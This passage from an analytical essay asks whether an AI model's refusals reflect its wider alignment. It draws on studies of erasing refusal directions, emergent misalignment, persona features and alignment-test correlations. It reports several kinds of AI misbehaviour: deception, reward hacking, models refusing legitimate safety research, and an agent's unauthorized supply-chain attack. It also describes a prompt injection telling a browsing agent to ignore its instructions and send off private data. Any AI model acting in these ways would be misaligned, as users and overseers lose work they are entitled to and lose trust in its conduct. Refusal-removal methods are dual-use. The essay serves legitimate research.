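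Frank argues that detecting a topic and acting on it are separate, and that post-training mainly teaches the second. Yi-1.5-9B detected the political topics but refused none of the questions in English and about 6% in Chinese, although problems with its data kept it out of the main results. GLM-Z1 answered all 32 political questions in English, including provocative ones about Tiananmen, but refused 3 of 16 in Chinese. It evidently had information about the events, and the language of the question affected whether it answered.

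The evidence from erasing the political direction is weaker than Frank's summary implies. Three of the four edited models had already answered many questions accurately before the edit that supposedly took them from censorship to accurate answers. Across 32 answers, the number that a human rater judged accurate rose from 15 to 17. The fourth model, Qwen3-8B, stopped refusing but began to make things up, for example replacing Tiananmen with Pearl Harbor. Frank classed 72% of its answers as confabulated. Erasing the policy in that model also damaged its knowledge, much as erasing refusal damaged Llama's moral judgment.

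A model can also fail to use what it represents when no norm is at stake, and post-training can evidently fix this or make it worse. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked six pretrained models and their post-trained versions whether German texts came from a human or an AI. Probes could tell the texts apart, but the models' answers often favored the wrong label, and post-training made them worse on average. Post-training helped with negated statements. Probes could already detect whether the statements were true, but several pretrained models didn't use that information in their answers until after post-training. The changes involved early or middle layers, so they went deeper than a final adjustment of style.

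### Understanding a norm and being moved by it

One reading of these findings is that the norm is thin, because post-training builds the refusal signal largely from scratch, a new final layer can reproduce the signal's effect, and refusal often gives way after a few forced words. Another is that the model's moral understanding is deep but refusal makes little use of it. Most of the measurements are compatible with both readings, and the main difference is what counts as the norm. Premise 2 looks right for OLMo and doubtful for Llama if the norm is only the policy of declining certain requests. If the norm also includes the understanding of right and wrong behind that policy, the premise is wrong for OLMo, because that understanding forms in pretraining and survives the edit.

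The second reading is more favorable to the models, but it is less reassuring about alignment than it may seem. A model understands a norm if it can tell which acts would break it, but alignment requires that this judgment change what the model does. A con artist can understand exactly why it is wrong to cheat pensioners and use that understanding to win their trust. Results like OLMo's support Beren Millidge's claim that values are easy for models to learn, but only in the sense of understanding them. The results are also consistent with the view of Soares, who expects a capable system to understand what people want and doubts that it will act accordingly.

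Whether OLMo understood the moral content of a request made little difference to whether it complied. On borderline requests, it complied 77% of the time when it understood that content and 73% of the time when it didn't. If understanding had influenced its behavior, it should have complied less often when it understood.

GPT-OSS responded more to reasons. When Reblitz-Richardson inserted into its reasoning an argument that a harmless request was dangerous, it refused in all 7 cases. An argument that a harmful request was acceptable turned 6 of 10 refusals into compliance, and 5 of 10 in a repeat. A model that weighs reasons before it acts can use its moral understanding, but someone can also talk it out of refusing with a bad argument.

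Llama comes closest to refusing because of its moral understanding, and it kept about half of its refusals after the edit that removed all of OLMo's. Reblitz-Richardson proposes training other models so that their refusals depend on more of their moral representation, then testing whether those refusals become harder to remove. It is still a hypothesis that this dependence makes refusals harder to remove, because the models also differ in developer, size and training, any of which could explain why Llama kept more of its refusals.

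## Whether refusal stands for the rest of a model's conduct

Even if every chat model's refusals were as thin as OLMo's seem to be, the conclusion about alignment would depend on premise 3, that refusal is a fair sample of alignment. Alignment also covers whether a model tells the truth, admits its mistakes, works properly when nobody is checking and accepts correction. One drop of blood can represent the rest because blood is well mixed, but it is much less clear that refusal represents these other parts of alignment.

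### The exchange under the 2024 post

*Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* appeared in April 2024, and its readers soon disagreed about whether refusal had much to do with alignment. A commenter named Zack called it great work but was disappointed that researchers who worry about human extinction took the "safety" framing of refusals seriously. Zack argued that a model that does what its user asks is not misaligned, or is misaligned only with "corporate censorship policies". On this view, robust refusals matter mainly because they would prove that developers can make a model keep to a policy against its users' wishes, an ability worth having.

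Zack added in passing that training models to follow instructions had "turned out to generalize better" than safety training. Zack thought it was bad that nobody had chosen this outcome, because people should choose an AI's properties instead of accepting whichever ones are easy to train.

The remark poses a problem for the argument from the refusal switch. In post-training, developers teach models both to refuse some requests and to follow instructions. A model with only pretraining may respond to a request for a soup recipe by writing three more requests, as if it were completing a list. Following instructions is also a large part of what developers mean by alignment, and OpenAI lists faithfulness to human intent first among the five values in its Model Spec. Erasing the refusal direction removes the habit of refusing but leaves the habit of following instructions. Researchers count the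 edit as a success when the model follows instructions it used to decline.

Following instructions is partly a capability, since a model has to understand what the user wants. But a model that understands a request could still ignore it, and whether it does so is a matter of conduct. So rather than call instruction-following a capability, someone who accepts the argument would do better to reply that obeying whoever is typing isn't the kind of alignment Soares worries about. That seems right, but if obedience is too shallow to count as alignment, then refusals that developers instill by similar methods may be too shallow as well.

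Neel Nanda, who supervised the project and co-wrote the post, replied to Zack that the project was mainly interpretability work, which studies what happens inside models. The team wanted to check that it understood a model's insides well enough to do something on a real task, and it was not claiming that refusals are a very important safety problem. Nanda agreed that much of the censorship is silly, but he still thought refusals matter for preventing misuse, because models will eventually be able to help terrorists make better biological weapons and companies will want to offer access to those models. He did not think refusals were very relevant to deceptive alignment, the danger that a model behaves well in training while it pursues other aims.

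Nanda's distinction matters because Soares's forecast is about deception and resistance to shutdown. In misuse, a person has the bad aim and the model is too obliging, whereas in deceptive alignment the model itself has the bad aim. Such a model would have good reason to refuse harmful requests while its developers were watching, since refusing would make it look safe. Refusals would therefore be poor evidence that a model has good aims, and it is hard to see why their loss should be good evidence about its aims either.

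Another commenter objected that Zack's view could not be right for a system with real power, which must be able to refuse people who lack the authority to ask for certain things. The commenter's example was that President Biden would not agree to a nuclear strike on China just because someone asked nicely and he didn't want to disappoint them. Another comment gave the more ordinary example of a model that browses the web and finds a page with planted text telling it to ignore its earlier instructions and send off private data. Resisting that text amounts to refusing. Someone replied that the question then becomes who the user is.

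This is the best point in the thread in favor of premise 3. Declining an order from the wrong person is central to alignment, and any system that acts on people's behalf needs to do it. However, the original experiments on the switch used requests for things like defamatory articles and phishing emails. They did not test whether an edited model becomes more likely to obey an instruction planted on a web page. It might, if models use the same mechanism to refuse harmful requests and to ignore planted instructions. It might also keep ignoring planted instructions because they interfere with the user's task.

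Part of the disagreement comes from the definition of alignment, which refers to what developers intend, what users intend and what people value, and these can conflict. When a hobbyist removes a model's refusals and shares the edited model with people who want one that never refuses, it does what its latest developer and its users intend. But if it then helps someone build a bomb, it is less aligned with what most people value. Whether the edit made the model less aligned overall depends on which of these matters most, and that can't be determined by measuring activations.

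### Capability control as a separate goal

Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that developers conflate alignment with capability control in post-training. They define alignment as following human intentions and values, and say it depends heavily on context. An explanation that is fine in a classroom can be unethical or illegal elsewhere. They define capability control as setting hard limits on what a system may do, regardless of the context or how cleverly someone asks. In their example, a model should never give anyone detailed operational guidance on making human pathogens more lethal.

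Siddiqui and colleagues discuss refusal training as a method of capability control. They distinguish suppressing a capability from removing it, and place training on demonstrations and preferences mostly under suppression. On this account, the knowledge should be expected to come back when someone erases refusal, because nothing in the training was designed to remove it. The result shows that developers chose a weak method of control, but it provides little evidence about whether the model shares anyone's values.

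If refusal belongs entirely to capability control, premise 3 fails by definition. In practice, refusal falls somewhere between capability control and alignment. OpenAI wants its model to refuse the shoplifter and help the shopkeeper, which requires the sensitivity to context that Siddiqui and colleagues associate with alignment. They also observe that attackers exploit this sensitivity by presenting harmful requests as educational ones. Developers are therefore using a flexible habit to enforce what they would like to be a fixed limit, and the habit can fail to enforce that limit even if the model has learned it well.

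There is still a decent argument for premise 3. Companies have spent years making refusals hold, and if even this part of alignment is easy to remove, the parts that get less attention are presumably weaker. But effort is difficult to compare across behaviors. Only a small share of a model's training examples train it to refuse, while nearly all of them train it to be accurate, relevant and polite. Refusal is also an exception to the general rule of doing what the user asks. A model can implement an exception with a single yes-or-no decision, but honesty in a long conversation about someone's tax return has no obvious single decision behind it. Refusal may be easy to switch off because it is unusual in this way, in which case it would be a poor sample of the model's other behavior.

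### Stock forecasts by models that no longer refuse

Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, tested whether erasing refusal changes a model's behavior on a task that it never refuses. The models forecast whether the shares of 60 companies on the Warsaw Stock Exchange would go up or down in each of 18 weeks between March and July 2026. For each forecast, every model received the same analysts' briefs and the same transcript of a debate about the company. Each model also gave its confidence as a number between 0 and 1 and wrote a sentence arguing against its own decision.

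Fafuła compared two original models, Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3, with copies from which a publisher of "abliterated" models had removed refusal. Each of the four models made 1,080 different forecasts five times, for a total of 21,600. The two originals never refused. Weekly share price movements are close to random, so a consistent difference between an original and its edited copy would reflect a difference in inclination rather than skill.

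| Effect of erasing refusal | Gemma 4 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of forecasts that were "up" | +12.2 points | +7.4 points |
| Average stated confidence (0 to 1) | −0.008 | +0.109 |
| Words of doubt per 100 words of self-criticism | 3.68 → 2.73 | 3.46 → 1.29 |

The edited models were more optimistic than the originals in both families, by 8.5 to 16.0 points for Gemma and 5.0 to 9.7 points for Qwen (95% confidence intervals). A rising market can't explain the gap, because each edited model and its original forecast the same market, and the edited models were also more optimistic in weeks when it fell. Stated confidence moved in opposite directions in the two families, by very different amounts. Gemma's average barely changed, but the share of its forecasts with a confidence of 0.60 or less grew from 16% to 30%.

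These results are evidence that the edit changes more than refusal. The task gave the models nothing to refuse, so if the edit removed only refusal, an original and its edited copy would have made the same forecasts apart from chance. General damage is not a good explanation for the difference, because every model kept producing correctly formatted answers and Qwen followed the detailed instructions equally well before and after the edit.

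The results do not show that the model's values changed. Expecting a share to rise is not dishonest, and it harms nobody in the experiment. Fafuła notes that the optimism could be part of a more general positivity or agreeableness, and that separating the two would take tests outside finance. Another untested possibility is that the refusal direction represents something like "danger", as the 2024 team allowed. A model with a weaker representation of danger might find fewer risks in a company's accounts, which would be a change in its beliefs, not its values.

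The confidence figures are the most relevant to alignment, because an honest forecaster doesn't claim more certainty than it has. The edited Qwen became more confident without justification, since none of the four models showed any skill, but the edited Gemma became slightly less confident. When criticizing their own forecasts, both edited models used fewer words such as "risk" and "uncertainty" and more phrases like "although". If erasing refusal affects candor about doubt, it evidently doesn't do so consistently.

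The study tested only two edited models, both from one publisher whose exact method is not fully public, and both performed one role in one language, Polish. Fafuła also did not test copies with a random direction erased, so some of the effect might come from editing the weights at all, rather than from removing refusal in particular. The edited Gemma came with an outdated formatting file that garbled its instructions, so Fafuła discarded that run and repeated it. An earlier pilot, with models compressed in mismatched ways, had suggested that the edit cuts out low-confidence forecasts, but the clean comparison reversed that finding for Gemma.

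*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tested whether models could detect a concept when its direction was inserted into their activations. Partly erasing refusal in five models widened the gap between correct detections and false alarms by 15 to 58 percentage points at the best settings, depending on the model. At one standard strength of insertion, the average gain ranged from almost nothing in OLMo-3.1 to 33 points in Gemma 3. Erasing a random direction of the same size mostly gave no gain.

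One explanation is that post-training teaches models to deny anything like inner states, and that these denials share some mechanisms with refusal. Joad and colleagues found a separate kind of refusal for requests that treat the model as a person. If the explanation is right, the edit made the models' reports about themselves more accurate, a small gain in something close to honesty. But the researchers estimated detection from how strongly a model favored "Yes" over "No", and they did not test its conduct more broadly.

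### How alignment tests vary together across models

If premise 3 is right and refusal is a fair sample of alignment, models that handle harmful requests well should also tend to do well on tests of honesty, flattery and cheating. To check how far alignment tests agree in general, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI compared 13 of its models, from o3 to GPT-5.5, on 33 tests in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026). One test measures how models respond to harmful requests. Others cover deception, factual accuracy, sabotage, and reward hacking, which means gaming the measure of success instead of doing the task.

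They used rank correlation, which depends only on the order in which each test places the models. If d is the difference between a model's ranks on two tests and n is the number of models, then without ties the correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

The correlation is 1 when both tests rank the models in the same order, −1 when the orders are opposite, and around 0 when they are unrelated. Suppose one test ranks four models 1, 2, 3, 4 and another ranks them 2, 1, 4, 3. Each model's rank differs by one, so Σd² is 4 and the correlation is 1 − 24/60 = 0.6.

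The average correlation between OpenAI's tests was 0.107, which is small but more than luck would produce. When the researchers shuffled the scores among the models 10,000 times, 95% of the average correlations fell between −0.019 and 0.029.

They also looked for a common factor with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted total of the test scores that captures the most variation among models. This total, called the first component, explained 28.2% of the variation. With only 13 models, some total will always fit fairly well by chance. In the shuffled data, the first component usually explained between 15.3% and 20.8%, so the real scores exceeded chance by about 7 to 13 percentage points.

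More capable models may do better on some alignment tests just because they know more. Adjusting for scores in science, mathematics and programming lowered the average correlation between tests to 0.063, but the first component still explained 28.8% of the variance, so something other than general ability seems to make the scores correlate.

What this means for refusal is easiest to see by squaring the correlation, which gives the share of variation in ranks on one test that ranks on another can account for. For a typical pair of tests, this is 0.107², or about 1%. A whole set of tests does much better. If every pair had a correlation of exactly ρ, the average of k tests would correlate with one further test at

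ρ√(k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ))

With ρ = 0.107 and k = 32, this comes to 0.29. In a very similar calculation, OpenAI's researchers used the first component of 32 tests to predict the one they had left out, and got an average correlation of 0.288. School exams work the same way, in that one question is a poor guide to a pupil's ability but thirty together are a fairly good one. Refusal is like one of those questions. It can reflect a common factor, so it is probably some evidence of a model's alignment, but nobody should judge alignment from it alone.

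Some pairs of measures were much more closely correlated than others. A combined score for seven desirable traits, such as truthfulness and openness to correction, had a correlation of 0.85 with an internal test of factual accuracy and 0.84 with a test of deception. But two tests of reward hacking were not strongly correlated with each other, although they are supposed to measure the same thing. Jagadeesh and colleagues name several tests that go with the first component, including ones for deception, factual accuracy, health advice and harmful flattery, but none for refusing harmful requests. The list is not exhaustive, but it does not support the idea that refusal is an especially good indicator of the rest of a model's conduct.

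The analysis could overstate or understate how strongly the test scores are related. All 13 models come from OpenAI, which has improved its training over time. Newer models may score better on many tests because OpenAI worked on each problem separately, which would create a common factor even if the models had no shared trait behind it. The models also had similar training and may all behave fairly similarly, which tends to make correlations look weaker. A comparison that included carelessly trained models might find much stronger correlations.

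Such comparisons also don't show how removing refusal would affect a model's other conduct. Models that refuse well might also be honest because the same careful developers trained them, and erasing refusal could still leave their honesty intact. Similarly, cars with good brakes tend to have good airbags because careful manufacturers fit both, but cutting the brake line does not disable the airbags. OpenAI's training experiment suggests that other good conduct can change separately from refusal, since the gains remained when the researchers counted only the answers in which neither model refused.

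Some behavioral tests also distinguish refusal from the conduct that Soares fears. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in a simulated AI company. They found no confirmed sabotage, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused to take part in safety research. These refusals obstructed legitimate work, so a developer would have been wrong to take them as a sign of good alignment. Conversely, models that have become broadly misaligned through narrow training can still refuse harmful requests.

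In October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) examined why Claude Mythos 5 had pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, an attack on software that other people's programs rely on. AISI's *Incident Report* describes AI agents taking sustained, unauthorized action against real people and organizations during a cyber test. Counting refused requests would not measure a model's tendency to act this way.

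### The missing experiment

The most direct test of premise 3 would test a model for honesty, sabotage and power-seeking before and after erasing its refusal direction. Nobody seems to have published such a test. Existing results on truthfulness scores, moral judgment and stock forecasts come close, but none shows whether an edited model is more willing to deceive its user or resist correction.

The researchers would have to choose the tests carefully, because many alignment tests count a refusal as good behavior. For example, a test might have 100 tasks. In 60, the user openly asks for something harmful. In the other 40, the user asks for ordinary work, and the model has a chance to cheat or lie unprompted. The original model refuses 55 of the 60 and behaves well in 38 of the 40, for a score of 93. The edited model refuses nothing but behaves well in the same 38, for a score of 38. Its alignment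 appears to have collapsed, but its unprompted conduct is as good as before. The useful part of the test is the 40 tasks that neither version has any reason to refuse. Fafuła's design follows the same principle.

For honesty, the researchers could record what a model believes about a fact, then give it a role in which a false statement would be convenient, such as selling a used car with a faulty gearbox. For sabotage, they could give it legitimate programming work and check the code for hidden faults, much as Souly and colleagues did. For power-seeking, they could have it run a simulated business and count how often it takes more money or access than the job requires. To tell a change of character from ordinary damage, they would also need standard tests of ability and copies of the model with random directions erased.

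If refusals disappeared and the model's other conduct stayed the same, refusal would be a poor sample of that model's alignment, at least in the sense that the rest does not depend on it. If honesty and restraint also got worse, premise 3 would gain support, but premise 2 would lose some, because the edit would have removed more than a thin layer in front of intact knowledge. The two premises are therefore hard to support together, since the less an edit changes besides refusal, the less it can show about the rest of the model's conduct.

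A defender of the argument could reply that refusal may be typical of alignment without being connected to the rest of it. Honesty, restraint and openness to correction might each be separate traits that are as easy to remove as refusal. To test this, researchers would have to try removing each trait in turn and compare the effort with what it takes to remove refusal or a skill such as arithmetic.

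## Experiments in which narrow harmful training changes a model's character

Training a model to do one harmful thing can damage other parts of its character, which suggests that honesty, restraint and care for users are not separate traits. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for ordinary code and the assistant writes code with security holes. The resulting model praised dictators and recommended crimes in answer to questions unrelated to programming. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that in the original experiment, 20% of answers were misaligned on eight questions Betley's team had selected, and 6% on a set of 48 it had fixed in advance.

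Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code, and it began recommending crimes. Most of this effect disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course, so the code alone can't explain it. The experiment is the standard example of emergent misalignment and the main evidence against treating alignment as a collection of shallow, separate habits.

### Bad advice on cars and health

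In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) produced the effect without code, using bad advice in eight fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. For each field, they had GPT-4o write 6,000 user questions, each with a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. Training on either kind of wrong answer made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, as measured by 44 test questions, while training on the correct answers did not.

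After being trained on bad advice about car maintenance, for example, the model suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting when asked for quick ways to make money. Training on subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than training on obviously wrong ones, even though the obviously wrong ones were often absurd, such as telling someone never to see a doctor. An answer counted as misaligned only if it showed malicious intent or promoted something illegal or unethical, so one that just expressed a desire for more power did not count.

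Wang and colleagues also used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and a grader scores them. A score contains far less information than an example of bad advice, but rewarding inaccurate answers still made models broadly misaligned. The team suggests the models may already have had a representation of misaligned behavior, which training only had to strengthen.

A few bad examples don't always have this effect. When the team mixed good and bad data, mild misalignment appeared once 25% of the health answers, or 75% of the code examples, were bad. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tested GPT-4o and 12 open models at successive stages of training. It found that they learned the assigned task before they became misaligned, so stopping training early could avoid the problem. According to Nadaf, that study also found that the effect mostly does not reproduce across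 open models.

### Models that never learned to refuse

OpenAI has "helpful-only" versions of some models for internal tests. To make the one based on GPT-4o, developers left out the training examples that teach refusal and then rewarded the model for answering every request. If refusal were representative of alignment as a whole, this model should behave badly in general.

Training a model never to refuse did not cause the broad change of character that training on bad car advice did. Wang and colleagues gave the helpful-only model a misalignment score of 7%, which came from a few narrow areas, and found no general tendency toward malice. In one of those areas, the model sometimes suggested suicide to vulnerable users who had not raised it. The team thinks this probably came from the helpful-only training, which would mean that the training affected more than refusal.

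The researchers then trained the helpful-only model on bad advice, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary GPT-4o had, so refusal training had given the ordinary model no measurable protection. With reinforcement learning, however, a helpful-only version of the reasoning model o3-mini became substantially more misaligned than the standard version. The researchers guess that a model's initial behavior matters more when it learns from its own answers.

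A model that never learned to refuse differs from one whose refusals were erased, but the two are similar enough that this result counts against premise 3.

### What sort of character would answer like this?

Marks, Lindsey and Olah at Anthropic explain the spread as a kind of inference. Under their persona selection model, the way to predict the effect of a training example is to ask, "What sort of character would say y in response to x?" Training on the example should make the assistant more like that character. Someone who slips security holes into a customer's code is more likely to be malicious or sarcastic than to be a competent, ethical assistant, and malicious or sarcastic characters also say alarming things about other subjects.

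Bayes' rule shows how quickly such evidence can add up. Let P(c) be the initial probability that the assistant is character c, and P(y | x, c) the chance that this character gives answer y to request x. The updated probability of c is then proportional to

P(c) × P(y | x, c)

Suppose there is a 99% chance that the assistant is careful and a 1% chance that it is malicious. Given an ordinary coding request, a careful assistant writes insecure code 1% of the time and a malicious one 50% of the time. After one insecure example, the relative weights are 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099 for careful and 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 for malicious, so the probability of malice rises from 1% to about 34%. A second example raises it to about 96%.

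If the user asks for insecure code for a security course, however, both characters will probably supply it, perhaps 90% of the time. Because both are equally likely to comply, the probability of malice stays at 1%. These numbers are invented, and training adjusts a model's weights without calculating Bayes' rule, but the example shows how the same code can have different effects depending on the prompt. Developers can prevent the model from becoming broadly misaligned by adding an explicit request for insecure code to each training prompt.

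The same reasoning predicts broad changes unrelated to harm. In another experiment that Anthropic cites, researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it then gave the number of US states as 38. Both behaviors would be natural for a nineteenth-century speaker.

Wang and colleagues looked for such characters inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into many simpler features, each with its own direction. They picked the ten features, out of 2.1 million, that most strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest is most active on toxic speech by morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original model answer like a comically evil character, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several of the other features are associated with sarcasm.

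*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in four open models. Training on harmful medical, legal or security advice strengthened features related to jailbreak personas, sarcasm and manipulation, and weakened features related to refusal, empathy and the assistant's identity. In Gemma 3, strengthening one feature produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, while the harmful training produced them at most 35% of the time.

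They also searched a million web documents for text that activates these features and found recurring stories of villains and domination. Training on those documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but training on synthetic questions and answers derived from them did. The persona account can explain this, because the assistant's own replies are evidence about its character in a way that a novel about a tyrant is not.

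Training on human-written text can make a model broadly misaligned if the text takes the form of answers. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found this effect when they trained models on chemistry answers from a question-and-answer site. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment than the most upvoted ones, as the persona account would predict. But the most upvoted answers still caused some, and it is hard to see why a good chemistry answer would be evidence of bad character.

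### Blocking and adding a persona

Nadaf tested the persona explanation by intervening on Qwen2.5-14B, a 14-billion-parameter chat model. Before any harmful training, the model writes a response and then processes that text twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as careful. Because the response is identical both times, any difference in the activations comes from the description of the speaker.

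Nadaf repeated this for four subjects, including code and sport, and kept the four directions that best captured the difference in each. Together, a subject's four directions form its persona subspace. The persona subspaces for different subjects overlapped by 0.51 on average, where 1 is a perfect match. Two random subspaces of this size would overlap by only about 4/5,120, or 0.0008, because the model's activations have 5,120 dimensions. The model evidently represents a reckless programmer and a reckless sports coach in much the same way. About 82% of the shared part lay outside the directions for writing style.

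Nadaf then trained the model on harmful advice while erasing the persona subspace from its activations throughout. None of the resulting model's answers were misaligned, compared with 27.7% after the same training without the erasure. Erasing a random subspace of the same size instead gave a rate of 27.5%. The rate was still zero when Nadaf excluded from the erasure the part of the persona subspace that overlaps with the direction for the model's assistant role, which suggests that the erasure didn't work by disrupting that role.

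Adding the subspace to the original model, which had received no harmful training, raised the share of misaligned answers from 0% to 5.6%, 19.8% and 45.4% as the push grew stronger. A random push of the same strength produced none. Together, the erasing and adding results show that the subspace helps cause the behavior, as with refusal, although here the successful erasure took place during training.

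Erasing the subspace from the activations of an already misaligned model was much less effective, removing about 36% of the misalignment in Nadaf's experiment (95% interval 17% to 52%). By contrast, erasing refusal from a finished chat model often works, even as a permanent edit to the weights.

Nadaf tried three permanent edits to the weights, and none removed the disposition:

- One tried to take out the model's standing tendency to act badly while keeping its ability to portray a bad character. The ability suffered at least as much as the tendency.
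- Another subtracted the persona part of the weight changes that harmful training had made. That part was only 0.3% of the total change, and subtracting it did not reduce broad misalignment.
- The last cleared the subspace from the weights that write to it. When Nadaf then pushed the model toward the persona, misalignment returned at the same strength of push as in an unedited model, and about 97% of the persona representation had re-formed inside the cleared space.

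On this evidence, a bad character is harder to edit out of a model than refusal is. But all three edits target directions in the weights that barely overlap with the ones harmful training changes most, so a better-targeted edit might work. Nadaf also judged the edits by the probabilities the model assigned to prepared good and bad answers, and did not have the model write its own.

The model was supposed to learn to give harmful advice in one field without becoming misaligned elsewhere, but blocking the persona during training also stopped it from learning the harmful advice. On a scale where 1 is complete success at the trained task, its score fell from 0.902 to 0. Nadaf suggests that giving reckless advice in one field may already be part of the reckless persona. Some of the drop is automatic because the score used the same alignment ratings as the main test. The erasure may also have removed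 the model's capacity to represent a bad character, or any character, which Nadaf did not test.

In the first step of training, insecure code pushed the model toward misaligned answers slightly more than the same code with an educational framing did. But judges rated 1.8% to 5.2% of the trained models' answers as misaligned after training on insecure code and 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the educational version, the reverse of the original result. Ordinary chat data also pushed the model toward misaligned answers in the first step, somewhat more than insecure code did. Much of the drift in this model therefore seems unrelated to bad intent.

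Nadaf's results are good evidence that, in one model, a shared persona representation can cause broad misalignment. They are weaker evidence that the model infers a bad character from bad intent. Nadaf extracted the representation from a finished chat model, not a pretrained one, so it may come from post-training.

### Rival explanations

In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) propose that harmful training damages a model's ability to keep characters distinct. They asked models from four families to play 100 characters, such as a tour guide who specializes in Himalayan flora, and to rate 30 statements about morality from 0 to 5, ten times as each character. After training on insecure code, GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 in 73% of its answers, up from 19%. Training on secure code also raised the share, to 48%, so about half of the rise came from fine-tuning on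 code of any kind. A measure of how consistently the models answered also fell, by 75% on average after insecure code and by 60% after secure code.

If a misaligned model were only playing a villain, it should answer moral questions as a villain would. When the original models played toxic characters, they rated care and fairness low, but the models trained on insecure code still rated them high. A dishonest character might, however, give respectable answers on purpose. Costa and Vicente accept that collapse and a shift to a darker persona can occur together, and they detected no loss of general knowledge. To the extent that collapse caused the change, though, the change is partly damage to a skill and is weaker evidence about how values generalize.

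Another explanation is that the broad change is easier to learn. To become reckless only about money, a model has to learn the same change that would make it reckless about everything, plus a way of confining it to money. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes earlier findings that the broad solution is more stable than the narrow one and reaches a lower loss, which is the error that training tries to reduce. Zhang and colleagues looked for a narrow solution by training a model on risky financial advice with different learning schedules, which control the size of each adjustment to the weights. No schedule produced a model that learned the task equally well and was clearly better aligned.

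This explanation is compatible with the persona account, since an existing representation of reckless people would make the broad change easy to learn. If broad changes of character are easier to learn than narrow ones, that should help good training generalize too.

Narrow training may make a model misaligned even when the content is harmless. *Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) trained a Qwen model on wrong but harmless answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport. The more strongly the model disbelieved the answers, the more misaligned it became. With the mathematics data, the rate of misaligned answers rose from 4% after training on mildly wrong solutions to more than 60% after training on the most wrong ones.

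The team also taught the model single false facts. Some training sets had the assistant simply assert the fact, and others described a coherent world in which it was true. The model believed the facts more fully after the second kind of training, which also caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues conclude that the conflict between what a model asserts and what it believes may cause the misalignment.

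This still loosely fits the persona account, because a character who keeps asserting things it believes are false is a liar. But measurements along eight persona directions, including dishonesty, were similar for both versions and could not be used to predict which would do more damage. Either those directions don't capture something important about the character, or the conflict between belief and assertion has its own effect.

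### What happens to refusal

In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) built the EMERGE benchmark to compare refusal with other conduct. They trained eight open models on each of 13 datasets that can cause emergent misalignment, then measured eight kinds of bad behavior and, separately, how often the models refused. They left out test questions on the same subject as the training data so that they would not count simple repetition of the training task.

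The benchmark reports each change as a share of the room a model had to get worse. If r is the rate of a behavior before training and r′ the rate afterwards, the shift is

Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

A model that deceives in 50% of cases before training and 70% afterwards has a shift of 0.2/0.5, or 0.4. A shift of 0 means no change, and 1 means the worst possible result. The figures below are averages over the 13 datasets.

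| Model | All eight behaviors | Deception | Dangerous content | Refusal rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3 14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | 0.643 | −6.3 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | 0.275 | −4.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | 0.172 | −2.8 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | 0.083 | +2.5 |
| Gemma-3 4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | 0.105 | +3.8 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.197 | 0.334 | 0.088 | −1.6 |
| Gemma-4 31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | 0.032 | +0.9 |
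| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.000 | 0.0 |

Refusal rates hardly changed, while deception increased substantially in seven of the eight models. Both Gemma-3 models deceived much more but refused slightly more often, so a developer who tracked only refusals would have seen a small improvement. Ministral produced far more dangerous content, though its refusal rate fell by only six points. This is possible because a model can also avoid harm by giving a safe answer instead of refusing, and harmful training can replace those safe answers with harmful ones without affecting refusals.

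The figures somewhat exaggerate the rise in deception because the models already deceived in 46% to 70% of cases before training. This left little room for the rate to rise, so a modest increase produced a large shift. The averages could also hide a refusal rate that rose after some kinds of training and fell after others. Ministral lost almost seven points on tests of ability, so some of its apparent misalignment may be incompetence.

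Even so, the results complement those from the helpful-only GPT-4o, which lacked refusals but had no general tendency toward malice. The EMERGE models behaved worse while refusing about as often as before. If refusal and general behavior can change independently, refusal is a poor indicator of a model's character.

*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) studied models given training intended to shape their character. The models answered at most 1.4% of harmful requests and showed no blatant emergent misalignment. But when tested as agents, two versions trained on rules took harmful actions 9.6% and 6.5% of the time, compared with 2.4% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b.

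Refusal and character are still connected. Vetter and colleagues found that harmful training weakens features related to refusal. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) studied two small models and found that whether a model expresses a refusal depends on its persona.

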